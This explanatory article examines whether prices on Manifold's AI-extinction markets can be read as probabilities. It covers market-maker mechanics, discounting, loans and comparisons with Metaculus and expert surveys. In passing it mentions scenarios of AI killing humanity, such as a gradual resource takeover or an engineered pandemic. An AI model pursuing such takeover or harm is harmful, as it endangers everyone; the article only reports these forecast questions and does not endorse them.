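# AI extinction markets on Manifold and whether their prices can be read as probabilities

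## The extinction markets and how Manifold works

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet play money on future events, including whether artificial intelligence will kill everyone. Traders buy shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price of a share can often be read as the probability of the event. A user named James Dillard created one heavily traded market, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", which stood at 14% in June 2026. By then 814 people had traded in it, for a total of about 4.2 million units of the site's currency. Dillard's next busiest question, on who would win the 2026 NBA Championship, had 266 traders and less than a twentieth of the volume.

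Taken at face value, a price of 14% means that these traders put the chance of extinction by AI this century at about one in seven. Whether that reading is right depends on what a Manifold price is and what normally keeps it accurate.

### How a trade works

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Their starting idea, which they describe as a "crazy new twist", was that the person who writes a question also decides how it came out. In their example, friends bet on whether a date would go well, and the person who went on the date judges the result. The founders admitted that a creator might judge dishonestly, or that traders might disagree with the verdict and have no recourse, but they built the site anyway. The verdict is called the market's resolution, and it triggers the payout.

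Manifold's currency is mana, written Ṁ. New users get some for free (Ṁ1,000 at the time of several of the market pages discussed below) and cannot cash it out. For a while Manifold also had sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars, but the extinction markets described here use mana.

In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it resolves NO. Someone who holds one of each gets Ṁ1 either way, so the two prices add up to Ṁ1. When the market is at 14%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.14 and a NO share about Ṁ0.86.

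On a stock exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. Many Manifold markets have too few traders for that, so the site supplies an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and always quotes a price. According to the Wikipedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, the program is called "maniswap" and is a version of the one used by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Manifold's formula includes a weighting that lets a market open at any price.

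Suppose the pool holds 860 YES shares and 140 NO shares. The price of YES is the NO shares' fraction of the pool, 140 out of 1,000, or Ṁ0.14. When a trader spends Ṁ14 on YES, the program converts the money into 14 YES shares and 14 NO shares, since each pair is worth Ṁ1, and adds them to the pool, which then holds 874 YES and 154 NO. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two numbers returns to its original value (860 × 140 = 120,400). That leaves about 782 YES shares in the pool and gives the trader about 92, at roughly Ṁ0.15 each. The quoted price has risen to 154 out of 936, or 16.5%. In a market with a much larger pool, the same Ṁ14 would hardly move the price.

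The trader collects Ṁ92 if the question resolves YES and loses the Ṁ14 if it resolves NO. The trader can also sell before then. If other people push the price up to 30%, the program will buy the 92 shares back for somewhat less than Ṁ28, nearly double the stake. In a market that runs to 2100, most people who make a profit will have to do so by selling early.

A creator can also cancel a market, which Manifold calls resolving it N/A. The site then reverses every trade, so nobody gains or loses mana.

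Traders cannot use mana elsewhere while it is tied up in an open position, which matters for very long bets. Manifold has at times eased this by lending traders part of their stake, interest-free, to bet on something else. The site takes the loan back when the first position ends.

### Why a price usually approximates a probability

The price is informative only because people have a reason to correct it, since the market maker's formula contains no information about the world. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains in a FAQ on prediction markets that if a share's price were badly wrong, someone could make easy money by trading against it.

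If a YES share costs *q* and the true probability of the event is *p*, buying YES yields an average profit of *p* − *q*, and buying NO at 1 − *q* yields *q* − *p*. Buying YES is therefore profitable on average when the price is too low, buying NO is profitable when it is too high, and neither is profitable when *q* = *p*. Each purchase moves the price toward the buyer's estimate. Alexander imagines a forecaster with a good record who gives the Democrats a 90% chance of winning an election while shares in their victory cost 30 cents. Someone who trusts the forecaster keeps buying as the price rises from 30 cents to 45 and then 60, and stops only at 90.

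Alexander tried to manipulate a Manifold market on whether Austin Chen, the site's co-founder, would face a felony charge. He spent 200 units of play money to push the price from 5% to 95%, and within an hour other traders had brought it back to 5%. This was only one attempt, on a question with a fairly obvious answer, but it shows that Manifold's users will correct a silly price even when the reward is only play money.

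Alexander lists several limits to this argument. A trader who can earn 5% a year in the stock market has no reason to fix a 4% error in a market that takes a year to resolve, and the problem is worse for questions decades away. Correcting a price that is off by 10% also loses money on average if there is a 15% chance that the site will collapse or resolve the question wrongly. In both cases, traders will correct the price only if they expect to be paid for being right, and within a reasonable time.

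### The other markets

Dillard's is one of several extinction markets with different creators, deadlines and rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that AI will very probably cause human extinction, made one with a 2030 deadline, as did Martin Randall, a Manifold user. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong that seems to date from early 2025, gives prices for both. The market for 2060, made by a user named James Bills, had 209 traders and a volume of Ṁ283,000 in June 2026, a small fraction of what Dillard's had attracted.

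| Question | Creator | Price | What happens on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Dillard | 14% (June 2026) | The answer is YES, with nobody left to resolve it |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2060? | Bills | 12% (June 2026) | The same |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? | Martin Randall | 5% (about early 2025) | The same |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? (cancelled early) | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 21% (September 2023), 13% (about early 2025) | No payout in any case: the market resolves N/A in 2027 |
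| Will humanity go extinct before 2030? (any cause) | Jack | Below Randall's (about 2023) | Written rule for NO only |

Unlike the others, Yudkowsky's market never pays anyone for being right about extinction. If humanity is still here in 2027, the market resolves N/A and everyone gets their mana back. Until then, gains and losses count toward a trader's current wealth, so someone who buys YES at 13% and sells at 20% can use the profit in other markets while this one stays open. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* explains that its traders are in practice betting on how the price will move. A user named Metastable opened a market on whether the price of "Eliezer's AI doom market" would be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it was on 27 September 2023, when it stood at 21%. In June 2026 traders gave that a 12% chance.

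The early cancellation also helps to explain how Yudkowsky's market could stand at 13% while Randall's stood at 5% on the same event. Normally, a trader could profit from such a gap by buying YES in Randall's market for Ṁ0.05 and NO in Yudkowsky's for Ṁ0.87, spending Ṁ0.92 to collect Ṁ1 whatever happened. Enough of these trades would pull the two prices together. But here, if humanity survives, Yudkowsky's market refunds the Ṁ0.87 and Randall's resolves NO, so the trader loses Ṁ0.05. The LessWrong post suggests another reason for the gap, which is that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his question. It adds that those people might also know more about the subject, so the gap alone does not show which price is better.

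The prices also fit together badly across deadlines. Extinction before 2030 would also count as extinction before 2060, so the later market's price should be at least as high, and higher if there is any added risk in between. Yet the same post lists the markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all at 12 or 13%, about the same as Yudkowsky's market for 2030. Read as probabilities, those prices would mean that almost all the risk through 2150 falls before 2030. It seems more likely that few traders bother to keep distant markets in line with one another, though some people may believe the risk is that concentrated. Another user, Nick Allen, has posted the question for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, and hardly anyone has traded on those markets.

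Jack's market on Manifold covers extinction from any cause and has the most carefully written rules of the group. Its definition of "human" comes from Metaculus, a site where forecasters state probabilities instead of trading shares. Under that definition, a human is a biological creature who descends through live births from people of around the year 2000, or who could have viable offspring with them. AIs and uploaded minds do not count. The market resolves NO if even one human is known to be alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030.

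The rules contain no line for YES. Randall complained in the comments that this was misleading, because anyone reading the title would expect the market to resolve YES if everyone died. Jack replied that YES was certainly the intent but nobody could promise to carry it out, and later said the omission was a joke. Jack did find one case in which the winners could collect. If every human had uploaded their mind to a computer, no biological humans would be left, so the question would resolve YES and the uploaded traders would get their mana, provided Manifold still existed.

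Another comment on the same page points out that this market's price was lower than that of Randall's market. The two prices can't both be correct probabilities, because extinction by AI is only one way humanity could go extinct. The commenter was not surprised, and blamed the mismatch partly on a well-known error, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, and partly on the bad incentives in such markets.

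Other creators have tried to account for extinction in their rules. The market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* offers answers such as an international moratorium, an "AI winter" in which progress stalls, and a benign superintelligence, and it resolves N/A if the world is "unambiguously dead". But someone would have to be alive to resolve it. The same problem affects markets on lesser disasters, such as *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and stood at 5%. A commenter there, apparently Yudkowsky, observed that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Traders can therefore bet only on the narrower case in which AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold can still settle its markets.

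Other questions take extinction as given. *AI Doom Markets*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, lists several, including "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" The leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. A user named Jonathan Ray asked whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

Yudkowsky has a second well-known market, which readers can easily confuse with the first. Its title is *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, and it closes in 2200. It lists many possible reasons, most of them lettered A to O, with prices that add up to roughly 100%. At one point after July 2025, the highest-priced reason, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. The second, at 15%, was that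 alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is easier than Yudkowsky predicts. An outcome counts as "okay" only if the future gets at least 20% of the value of the best attainable outcome and people now living don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

The question assumes a good outcome, and these percentages show how likely each answer is if that outcome happens. They would add up to the same total even if the chance of a good outcome were one in a thousand, so they don't measure the chance of survival. Yudkowsky warns on the page that a long list of ways for things to go well can make a good outcome feel more probable than it is.

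Manifold shows a percentage for markets that are simply about whether AI will wipe out humanity. In all of them, a YES holder who turns out to be right will be dead and so cannot win any mana, as the Manifold trader Scrooge McDuck points out in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*.

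## The case that the price is not a probability

Traders cannot collect on YES if extinction happens, which removes one reason to buy it. The case against reading the price as a probability also holds that people who trade to collect mana have no reason to consider how likely extinction is, whether they buy YES or NO.

### What the shares are worth to someone who wants to collect

A YES share is worth nothing to someone who trades only to collect the payout at resolution, and not to resell earlier or express an opinion. The share pays Ṁ1 only if everyone is dead, so even if this trader were certain that AI will kill everyone, they shouldn't pay Ṁ0.01 for it.

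A NO share pays Ṁ1 in every world where the trader is around to collect. Its drawback is the time cost, which is what the trader gives up by leaving mana in the bet until it resolves. Suppose mana grows at a yearly rate *r* in other markets, and this market has *T* years to run. Let *p* be the trader's probability of extinction and *n* the price of a NO share. Buying NO brings Ṁ1 at the end with probability 1 − *p*. Putting the same mana elsewhere brings *n*(1 + *r*)^*T*, but the trader survives to use that with the same probability, 1 − *p*. NO is the better choice if

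(1 − *p*) × 1 > (1 − *p*) × *n*(1 + *r*)^*T*

The factor 1 − *p* cancels, which leaves *n* < 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*. A NO share is therefore worth the same amount, 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, to a trader who puts the risk at 0.1% as to one who puts it at 90%.

In June 2026, Dillard's market was at 14% with 73.5 years to run. If mana earns 2% a year elsewhere, a NO share in it is worth 1/1.02^73.5, or about Ṁ0.23. NO costs less than that only when YES is above about 77%, so our trader won't buy NO below that level, and won't buy YES at any price. If only traders like this had come, the market would still be at whatever price below 77% Dillard had opened it at, whether 5% or 60%.

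At the actual price, a NO share costs Ṁ0.86 and pays Ṁ1 in 2100, a gain of 16% over 73.5 years, or about 0.2% a year.

The band of prices that can persist is narrower for markets that end sooner. A market that ends in January 2030 has about 3.1 years to run as of December 2026. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a NO share in that market is worth Ṁ0.86, so the band runs from 0 to about 14%. The table gives the top of the band for other cases.

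| Yearly return elsewhere | 3.1 years to run (2030) | 33.5 years (2060) | 73.5 years (2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 28% | 52% |
| 2% | 6% | 48% | 77% |
| 5% | 14% | 80% | 97% |

A narrower band doesn't make the price more accurate, because the band shrinks toward zero, whatever the true probability is. If traders lost nothing by waiting for the payout, a NO share would be worth Ṁ1, and they would buy NO until YES cost nothing, whatever they believed. Even with that loss, a trader who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 but cares only about mana should buy NO whenever YES is above 14%.

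Much of this argument assumes that traders cannot usefully spend mana before the catastrophe. If they could, they could enjoy it now, with certainty, instead of buying NO. A NO share would then be worth only (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*, so the trader's beliefs would matter again. In the 2030 example, someone with *p* = 50% would value NO at Ṁ0.43 and would buy it only when YES stood above 57%. In the 2100 market, with *p* = 14%, the top of the band would move only from 77% to 80%. Users can't cash mana out, so the assumption fits Manifold better than a site that uses dollars. Even if the assumption fails, YES remains worthless to a trader who holds to the end, so nothing pulls a price up when it is too low.

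The argument also leaves out resale, Manifold's loans and any scenario in which YES holders survive to collect. It relies on Manifold resolving the market correctly if humanity is still here. The site's possible closure before 2100 makes little difference, because it would also wipe out mana held in other markets, but a chance that someone resolves this market wrongly makes NO less attractive and widens the band.

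### Polls weighted by mana

Dillard's market would be less busy if all its traders reasoned like this. Some traders must be moving the price for another reason, perhaps to register an opinion. A commenter on Kendiukhov's LessWrong post about AI doom markets took this view, writing that the markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls" because traders in many of them can't benefit from a YES resolution. The commenter found such polls interesting but advised care in interpreting them.

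A mana-weighted poll counts people by how much they are willing to spend, rather than once each. In the small pool described earlier, with 860 YES shares and 140 NO shares, one alarmed user could push the price from 14% to 50% by spending about Ṁ207. NO would then cost Ṁ0.50, more than twice its value to someone who discounts a 2100 payout at 2% a year, so nobody trading for the payout would push the price back. The traders who undid Scott Alexander's manipulation of the Austin Chen market, by contrast, could expect that market to pay them. Moving a market as large as Dillard's would take far more mana, and its price reflects the spending of hundreds of people. But they are still a self-selected group, and the richest or most worried among them can count for more than all the rest.

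Scrooge McDuck also says that extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls" and that betting NO is unappealing because traders can get a better yearly return elsewhere. But a commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a forecasting newsletter post, reports seeing people bet against AI extinction with the reasoning "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

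Both attitudes make sense, but for different markets. If a market for 2030 stood at 20% today, NO would earn about 7.5% a year, and a trader who ignored the worlds where everyone dies would see that as a nearly risk-free return. The 2100 market offers only 0.2% a year, which is hardly worth a trade.

Jack, who made the market on extinction from any cause, made a stronger complaint. In a comment on that market, Jack called the incentive to be accurate the "superpower" of prediction markets and said that it turns into a negative for existential risks. A poll only lacks a reward for accuracy, whereas extinction markets, on Jack's account, reward people for betting against extinction whether or not they think it unlikely. The calculation above supports Jack for near deadlines, where the reward for buying NO is large enough to matter. For distant deadlines, the comparison to a poll seems to fit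 better, since the reward is too small to move the price.

*Futarchy, Xrisks and near misses*, an essay on using prediction markets to guide policy on existential risks, argues that uncollectable bets are a smaller problem than how irrational people are about these risks and how little a market can discipline them. Many such disasters, it points out, would leave survivors or take some time to kill everyone. In most markets, people who keep misjudging the odds lose their money and their influence on prices. In Dillard's market, someone who buys YES out of exaggerated fear doesn't lose the stake until 2100, and someone who buys NO out of complacency never learns of the mistake. But this is hard to separate from the payout problem, because if extinction bets settled quickly and paid the winners, the market would discipline bad forecasters in the usual way.

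### How extinction distorts other markets

Real-money markets would have the same problem. Robin Hanson, an economist and early advocate of prediction markets, writes in *Refuge Markets* that speculative markets have an obvious problem forecasting the end of the world, because "no one is left afterward to collect on bets".

Hanson applies the point to financial markets in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. The economists Pindyck and Wang had used US economic data from 1947 to 2008 to infer what investors believed about sudden, large losses of capital. Their estimates imply a 57% chance that a shock will destroy at least 15% of the capital stock within fifty years. Hanson extends their formula to two centuries and finds only a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a shock that destroys more than half of the capital stock. He notes that market prices would leave out extinction, since it would destroy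 all assets and investors together. An investor who expects extinction can't buy anything that will be worth more afterward.

Hanson nevertheless thought the figures were evidence against a high risk. He argued that if investors see almost no chance of losing 95% of all capital, extinction can't be very likely. He also asked why people who disagree aren't buying options that pay off in huge disasters, since they should expect to profit from them.

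This is a fair challenge to someone who expects a series of worsening disasters. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to go from little harm to killing everyone in a short time, because those options would never pay out. Hanson also acknowledged that the method would miss ways that very big disasters differ from small ones. His results are also very sensitive to the estimate of how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Using another pair of economists' estimate raised his figure for the chance of losing half of all capital within two centuries from 1.6 in 100,000 to 85%.

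Extinction can also distort the price of a bet on something else. In an example posted on LessWrong, a contract pays $1 if a fair die comes up 4, 5 or 6, so its price should be $0.50. But suppose the organiser cancels the bet on a 1 and refunds the price, *c*. The buyer then receives $1 half the time, *c* one time in six, and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5 + *c*/6. The buyer breaks even when this equals *c*, at a price of $0.60.

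The die is still fair, so the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is still one half. But the refund removes one of the three losing outcomes, so the price gives the chance of winning among the five outcomes that aren't refunded.

The same reasoning applies if everyone's death cancels all bets. Let P(X) be the chance of extinction before the bet settles, and P(X|E) the chance of it given that some event E happens. The break-even price of a bet on E is

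P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X))

Contracts on events that make extinction less likely will be overpriced, and those on events that make it more likely underpriced. The effect is tiny for most markets. The LessWrong example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of advanced chips and so might delay dangerous AI. If the chance of extinction within the year is 3% overall but only 0.2% given an invasion, a contract that should cost 9 cents would cost about 9.3.

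In an extinction market, E is extinction itself, so P(X|E) is 1 and the formula gives a price of zero whatever the risk. This matches the earlier calculation with no time cost. The formula is slightly wrong to treat death as a refund, because a trader loses the use of the stake from the day of the bet. That loss is the time cost, which allows prices above zero to persist.

### How the price compares with other forecasts

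If extinction prices were good probabilities, they should roughly agree with careful forecasts made in other ways. Forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy, without staking anything. In the comments on the any-cause market for 2030, Jack used a chain of Metaculus forecasts from about 2023 to argue that 14% was not an absurd figure:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task) by the beginning of 2027
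- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it kills at least 10% of people, reduces the population by at least 95%
- a 40% chance that humanity goes extinct after a fall of that size.

Multiplied together, these come to 3.6%. Jack thought the real figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated. If weak AGI arrives early, superintelligence probably follows it sooner. But the main Metaculus question on human extinction by 2100 was at 1.4%. Extinction by 2100 includes extinction this decade, so 3.6% and 1.4% can't both be right. Jack told readers not to take the 3.6% too seriously, and the last two steps have since changed a lot. By August 2025 the fourth was at 22%, according to the Metaculus page for Tamay's 2018 question *By 2100, will the human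 population decrease by at least 10%*, and by late 2025 the fifth was also at 22%. With those two numbers updated and the rest unchanged, the product falls to about 0.6%.

More recent Metaculus figures are low, though they concern slightly different events. In November 2025, about 1,700 forecasters put the chance at 1% on jzima's 2017 question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* A month earlier, 76 forecasters gave 2% on lbiii's 2024 question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The figure was also 2% on will_aldred's 2024 question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) reports a Metaculus estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

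These numbers are sometimes no more consistent with each other than Manifold's. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, while other questions on the site implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, or 3.66% with forecasters weighted by their track records. Some of that gap makes sense, since a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive. But if 22% of such collapses ended in extinction, as Metaculus users later estimated, even the 3.66% figure would imply an extinction risk of 0.8%.

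Metaculus can't reward a correct forecast of extinction either. If humanity survives, a user who says 0.1% will score better than one who says 10%, and if it doesn't, no one will be left to score them. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason. In a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone quoted a Metaculus user who half-jokingly recommended entering the lowest possible probability. Another person replied that, almost certainly, by 2100 either the forecaster will be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or the points will no longer matter to the forecaster, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the hope of a better score. The same person conceded that the incentive is stronger for questions with nearer dates. Another commenter put the chance that the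 points would ever matter at about one in 10,000.

Betting on a distant Manifold market ties up mana for a long time, which discourages people from pushing the price down. Forecasting on Metaculus ties up no mana, and any incentive from its points pushes forecasts toward zero. We should therefore expect long-dated extinction questions to show higher percentages on Manifold than on Metaculus, even if the same people with the same beliefs used both sites. Dillard's 14% against Metaculus's 2% or 3% fits that, but it would also fit if Manifold users were more worried about AI.

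The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tried to give forecasters a better reason to be accurate. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, worked in teams and explained their reasoning. They were scored on the long-range questions by how well they predicted one another's answers. The first two rows below show the median forecasts, as reported by Rose Hadshar and the institute, for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, which the tournament counted as extinction. The other two rows come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, and concern a much less severe event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years.

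| Forecasters and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022: AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026: over 10% die, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026: over 10% die, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Dillard's 14% is nearly five times the tournament experts' median for 2100 and about 37 times the superforecasters'. It is also higher than the median the 2026 experts gave for the milder catastrophe, even assuming rapid AI progress. The ratio is larger for 2030, where Martin Randall's market stood at 5% in early 2025 and the tournament experts had said 0.02%.

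Gaps this large make it hard to treat the market price as an estimate that any informed person would accept, but they don't show that the price is too high. The tournament could reward participants only for predicting each other's answers, not for being right about extinction, and a group that shares a mistake can score well that way. Its forecasts also date from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

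Faster AI progress would probably have raised the tournament participants' estimates, though perhaps not to the market's level. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Individual opinions vary far more than these medians suggest. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of AI doom that range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95%, from Yudkowsky. With views that far apart, a mana-weighted poll could produce 14% or almost any other number, depending on who takes part and how much they spend.

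## The case that the price still carries information

The argument that payout traders ignore the risk of extinction assumes that they hold their shares until the market resolves, but they can also profit by selling after alarming news raises the price, even if the market never resolves. Manifold recommends this kind of trade in its FAQ, partly because it frees mana for other bets. If extinction prices rise when new evidence suggests a higher risk, traders who notice the evidence first can profit by buying early, and their purchases make the price reflect that evidence sooner.

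A commenter made this point on Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, a market whose creator, Joshua, planned to cancel it after about a week. The commenter complained that this format had no consequences for bad answers, whereas Yudkowsky's original market "won't resolve but will still move", rewarding and punishing people as events unfold. (This probably meant Yudkowsky's market on why AI might have an okay outcome, but the argument applies equally to the extinction markets.)

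### What resale rewards

A trader who plans to resell is predicting the market's future price rather than whether extinction will happen. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Readers who want to win ignore their own taste and guess what the others, who are also guessing, will pick. Joshua similarly acknowledges in the description of the 2060 market that such questions partly reflect short-term trading on other people's opinions.

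The final payout limits this guessing in most markets, but anyone who sees an extinction market resolve will see YES shares pay nothing.

Resale also biases the price downward, because only living traders can resell. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2100 is 14%, and 2 percentage points of that fall within the next year. If humanity gets through the year, the remaining risk is (0.14 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 12.2%. Someone who buys YES at 14% and sells at 12.2% a year later loses mana. In an ordinary market, the 2% chance of a Ṁ1 payout during the year would exactly make up for this, since 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.122 is 0.14, but in an extinction market nobody would be alive to collect it. So even if all traders knew the true risk and expected the next buyer to pay a fair price, they would pay only 12.2%. If they expected every later buyer to reason the same way, the price would fall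 to zero.

Resale can therefore reward foresight only if some people trade for reasons other than resale and change their minds when the evidence changes. Speculators then earn mana by predicting what those people will come to believe. Because opinions about AI partly follow the evidence, the resulting price carries some information, but its changes are more informative than its level.

In Yudkowsky's 2030 market, even these profits are temporary. The planned cancellation will reverse them, even if that leaves some traders with a negative balance.

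### Loans

Manifold designed its loans to reduce how long a bet ties up a trader's mana. According to an older version of the Manifold FAQ, the site returned 2% of a trader's remaining stake every day as an interest-free loan. Someone who bet Ṁ1,000 got Ṁ20 back the next day, then 2% of the remaining Ṁ980, or Ṁ19.60, and so on. At that rate, half the stake comes back within 35 days and over 99% within a year.

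Some defenders of long-dated markets argue that, with these loans, the prospect of extinction distorts prices less than it seems to. Most traders don't expect the world to end by 2030, so they bet normally. Those who do can borrow and bet freely, because they don't expect to have to repay.

Most traders probably bet as they normally would, but that doesn't give them a reason to estimate the risk of extinction accurately. The loans could let someone who expects extinction afford to buy YES, but they don't give that person a reason to, because nobody repays a loan if everyone dies, whichever side they bet on.

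Loans do affect the price, because they make NO more attractive. Suppose Manifold immediately lends back a fraction *L* of the price *n* of a NO share. The trader puts up (1 − *L*)*n* and is left with 1 − *Ln* at the end, after repaying the loan. The same mana in other markets would grow to (1 − *L*)*n*(1 + *r*)^*T*. Both sums matter only if humanity survives, so the trader's estimate of the risk drops out, as it did without loans. NO is worth buying if

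*n* < 1 / (*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 + *r*)^*T*)

The table shows how high the YES price can go before these traders start buying NO.

| Share of the stake lent back | 2030 market, 5% a year elsewhere | 2100 market, 2% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 77% |
| 50% | 8% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In an ordinary market, the same loans make prices more accurate. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a blog post that argues for paying traders interest instead, explains that prices below 50% are too high and prices above 50% are too low because traders have to wait for their payout. Loans reduce this error, but only slightly over short periods. In the post's example, a trader bets Ṁ100 on a fair coin flip that settles in a week, and values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to this trader without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with loans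 of 1% a day. The error disappears only if Manifold immediately lends back the whole stake. The price of an election market would then equal the probability, but the price of an extinction market would be zero whatever the true risk.

Manifold has since restricted its loans. On Joshua's market, a trader calculated that daily loans would leave only about 9% of a stake tied up after two months, which implies a rate of about 4% a day, and asked whether this mostly solved the problem. Someone replied that it didn't, because there was now a "max leverage cap", which limits a trader's total loans relative to their wealth. Once traders reach the cap, a loan against a 2100 market takes the place of a loan against another position, so the opportunity cost of a long-term bet returns.

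The daily rate had fallen to 1.5% by late 2025 and then to 1%, according to comments on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026). In January 2026, Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced loans that charge 0.03% a day, about 11.6% a year, which first replaced the free loans and then were offered alongside them. It raised the cap on total loans from 50% to 100% of a user's net worth, but limited loans on any single market to 5%. Manifold also began paying 5% yearly interest on open positions, then stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

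By April 2026, free loans were 1% to 3% of the value of a user's positions per day, depending on their subscription. The limit of 5% per market still applied, now as a share of equity (the value of a user's positions minus their loans). A trader with Ṁ10,000 of equity could borrow at most Ṁ500 against Dillard's market. The loans would eventually cover nearly all of a small bet, but only a quarter of a Ṁ2,000 bet.

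Traders differ in how much they care about this. In a comment on the January announcement, one active trader said that when free loans became unavailable, they raised the minimum advantage they required before betting from 1.8% to 4%. But a commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) thought most users weren't very sensitive to small differences in expected profit. This commenter saw the lack of feedback as the bigger obstacle to long-term forecasting, since nobody knows whether Manifold will still exist in 2029. If that is right, few people will buy NO just because the formula favours it, which would help keep extinction prices above zero but wouldn't make them accurate.

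### Cases in which YES could pay

YES shares could have value in some scenarios. One is the mass uploading that Jack described. Another is that an AI might wipe out humanity and still resolve the markets correctly, a possibility Jonathan Ray raises in a question on Kendiukhov's list. That question is hard to settle, because an AI that resolved markets wrongly would be hard to rely on to resolve this one NO.

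Let *u* be the fraction of extinction scenarios in which YES holders can collect and use their mana. Leaving aside the time cost, a trader who considers only the worlds where they can collect would value a YES share at

*pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*)

If the chance of extinction is 14% and YES holders can collect in one extinction scenario out of ten, a share is worth about Ṁ0.016. If they can collect in one out of a hundred, it is worth Ṁ0.0016. This puts a very low floor under the price, and the floor depends mostly on scenarios that few people fear, such as everyone choosing to live on as software. Scenarios in which an AI kills all the users add nothing to *u*, even if their accounts are credited afterwards.

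### Opinion and reputation

A better explanation for prices like 14% is that many traders don't care about the payout. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction markets will be biased towards survival because YES buyers can't collect. Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, replied in the comments that this was true but not very relevant in practice, because traders often just want to make the number correct, either to inform others or to show that they were right. Metaculus relies on a similar motive and has encouraged forecasters to enter their true beliefs on questions where extinction would bias the scoring.

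The strongest argument for taking the prices seriously is that traders want to be right, because that motive doesn't depend on collecting a payout. But wanting to be right doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a desire for reputation favors NO just as a desire for mana does. A NO buyer could point to a correct forecast in 2100, but if YES were correct, nobody would be left to take or give credit for it. Traders who simply report what they believe avoid this bias, but the price is then a poll of their opinions.

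People use such prices as a starting point for their own estimates. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post, starts from a Manifold price of 13%, counts all the weak arguments for doom together as one bit of evidence, and arrives at 30%, although one bit doubles the odds, which would give 23%. A price like this is close to the results of some expert surveys. But if the market is a poll, we should expect it to resemble other polls, and a survey that chooses its respondents and counts each of them once is the better source.

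### Manifold's track record

Another defence is that Manifold's prices have usually been accurate. Manifold says that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, and that it beat all other prediction market platforms in the 2022 US midterm elections. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a calibration check by an analyst, Vincent Luczkow, who grouped markets by their price halfway through their duration and counted how many in each group resolved YES. If the site is well calibrated, about 10% of the markets priced at 10% should resolve YES.

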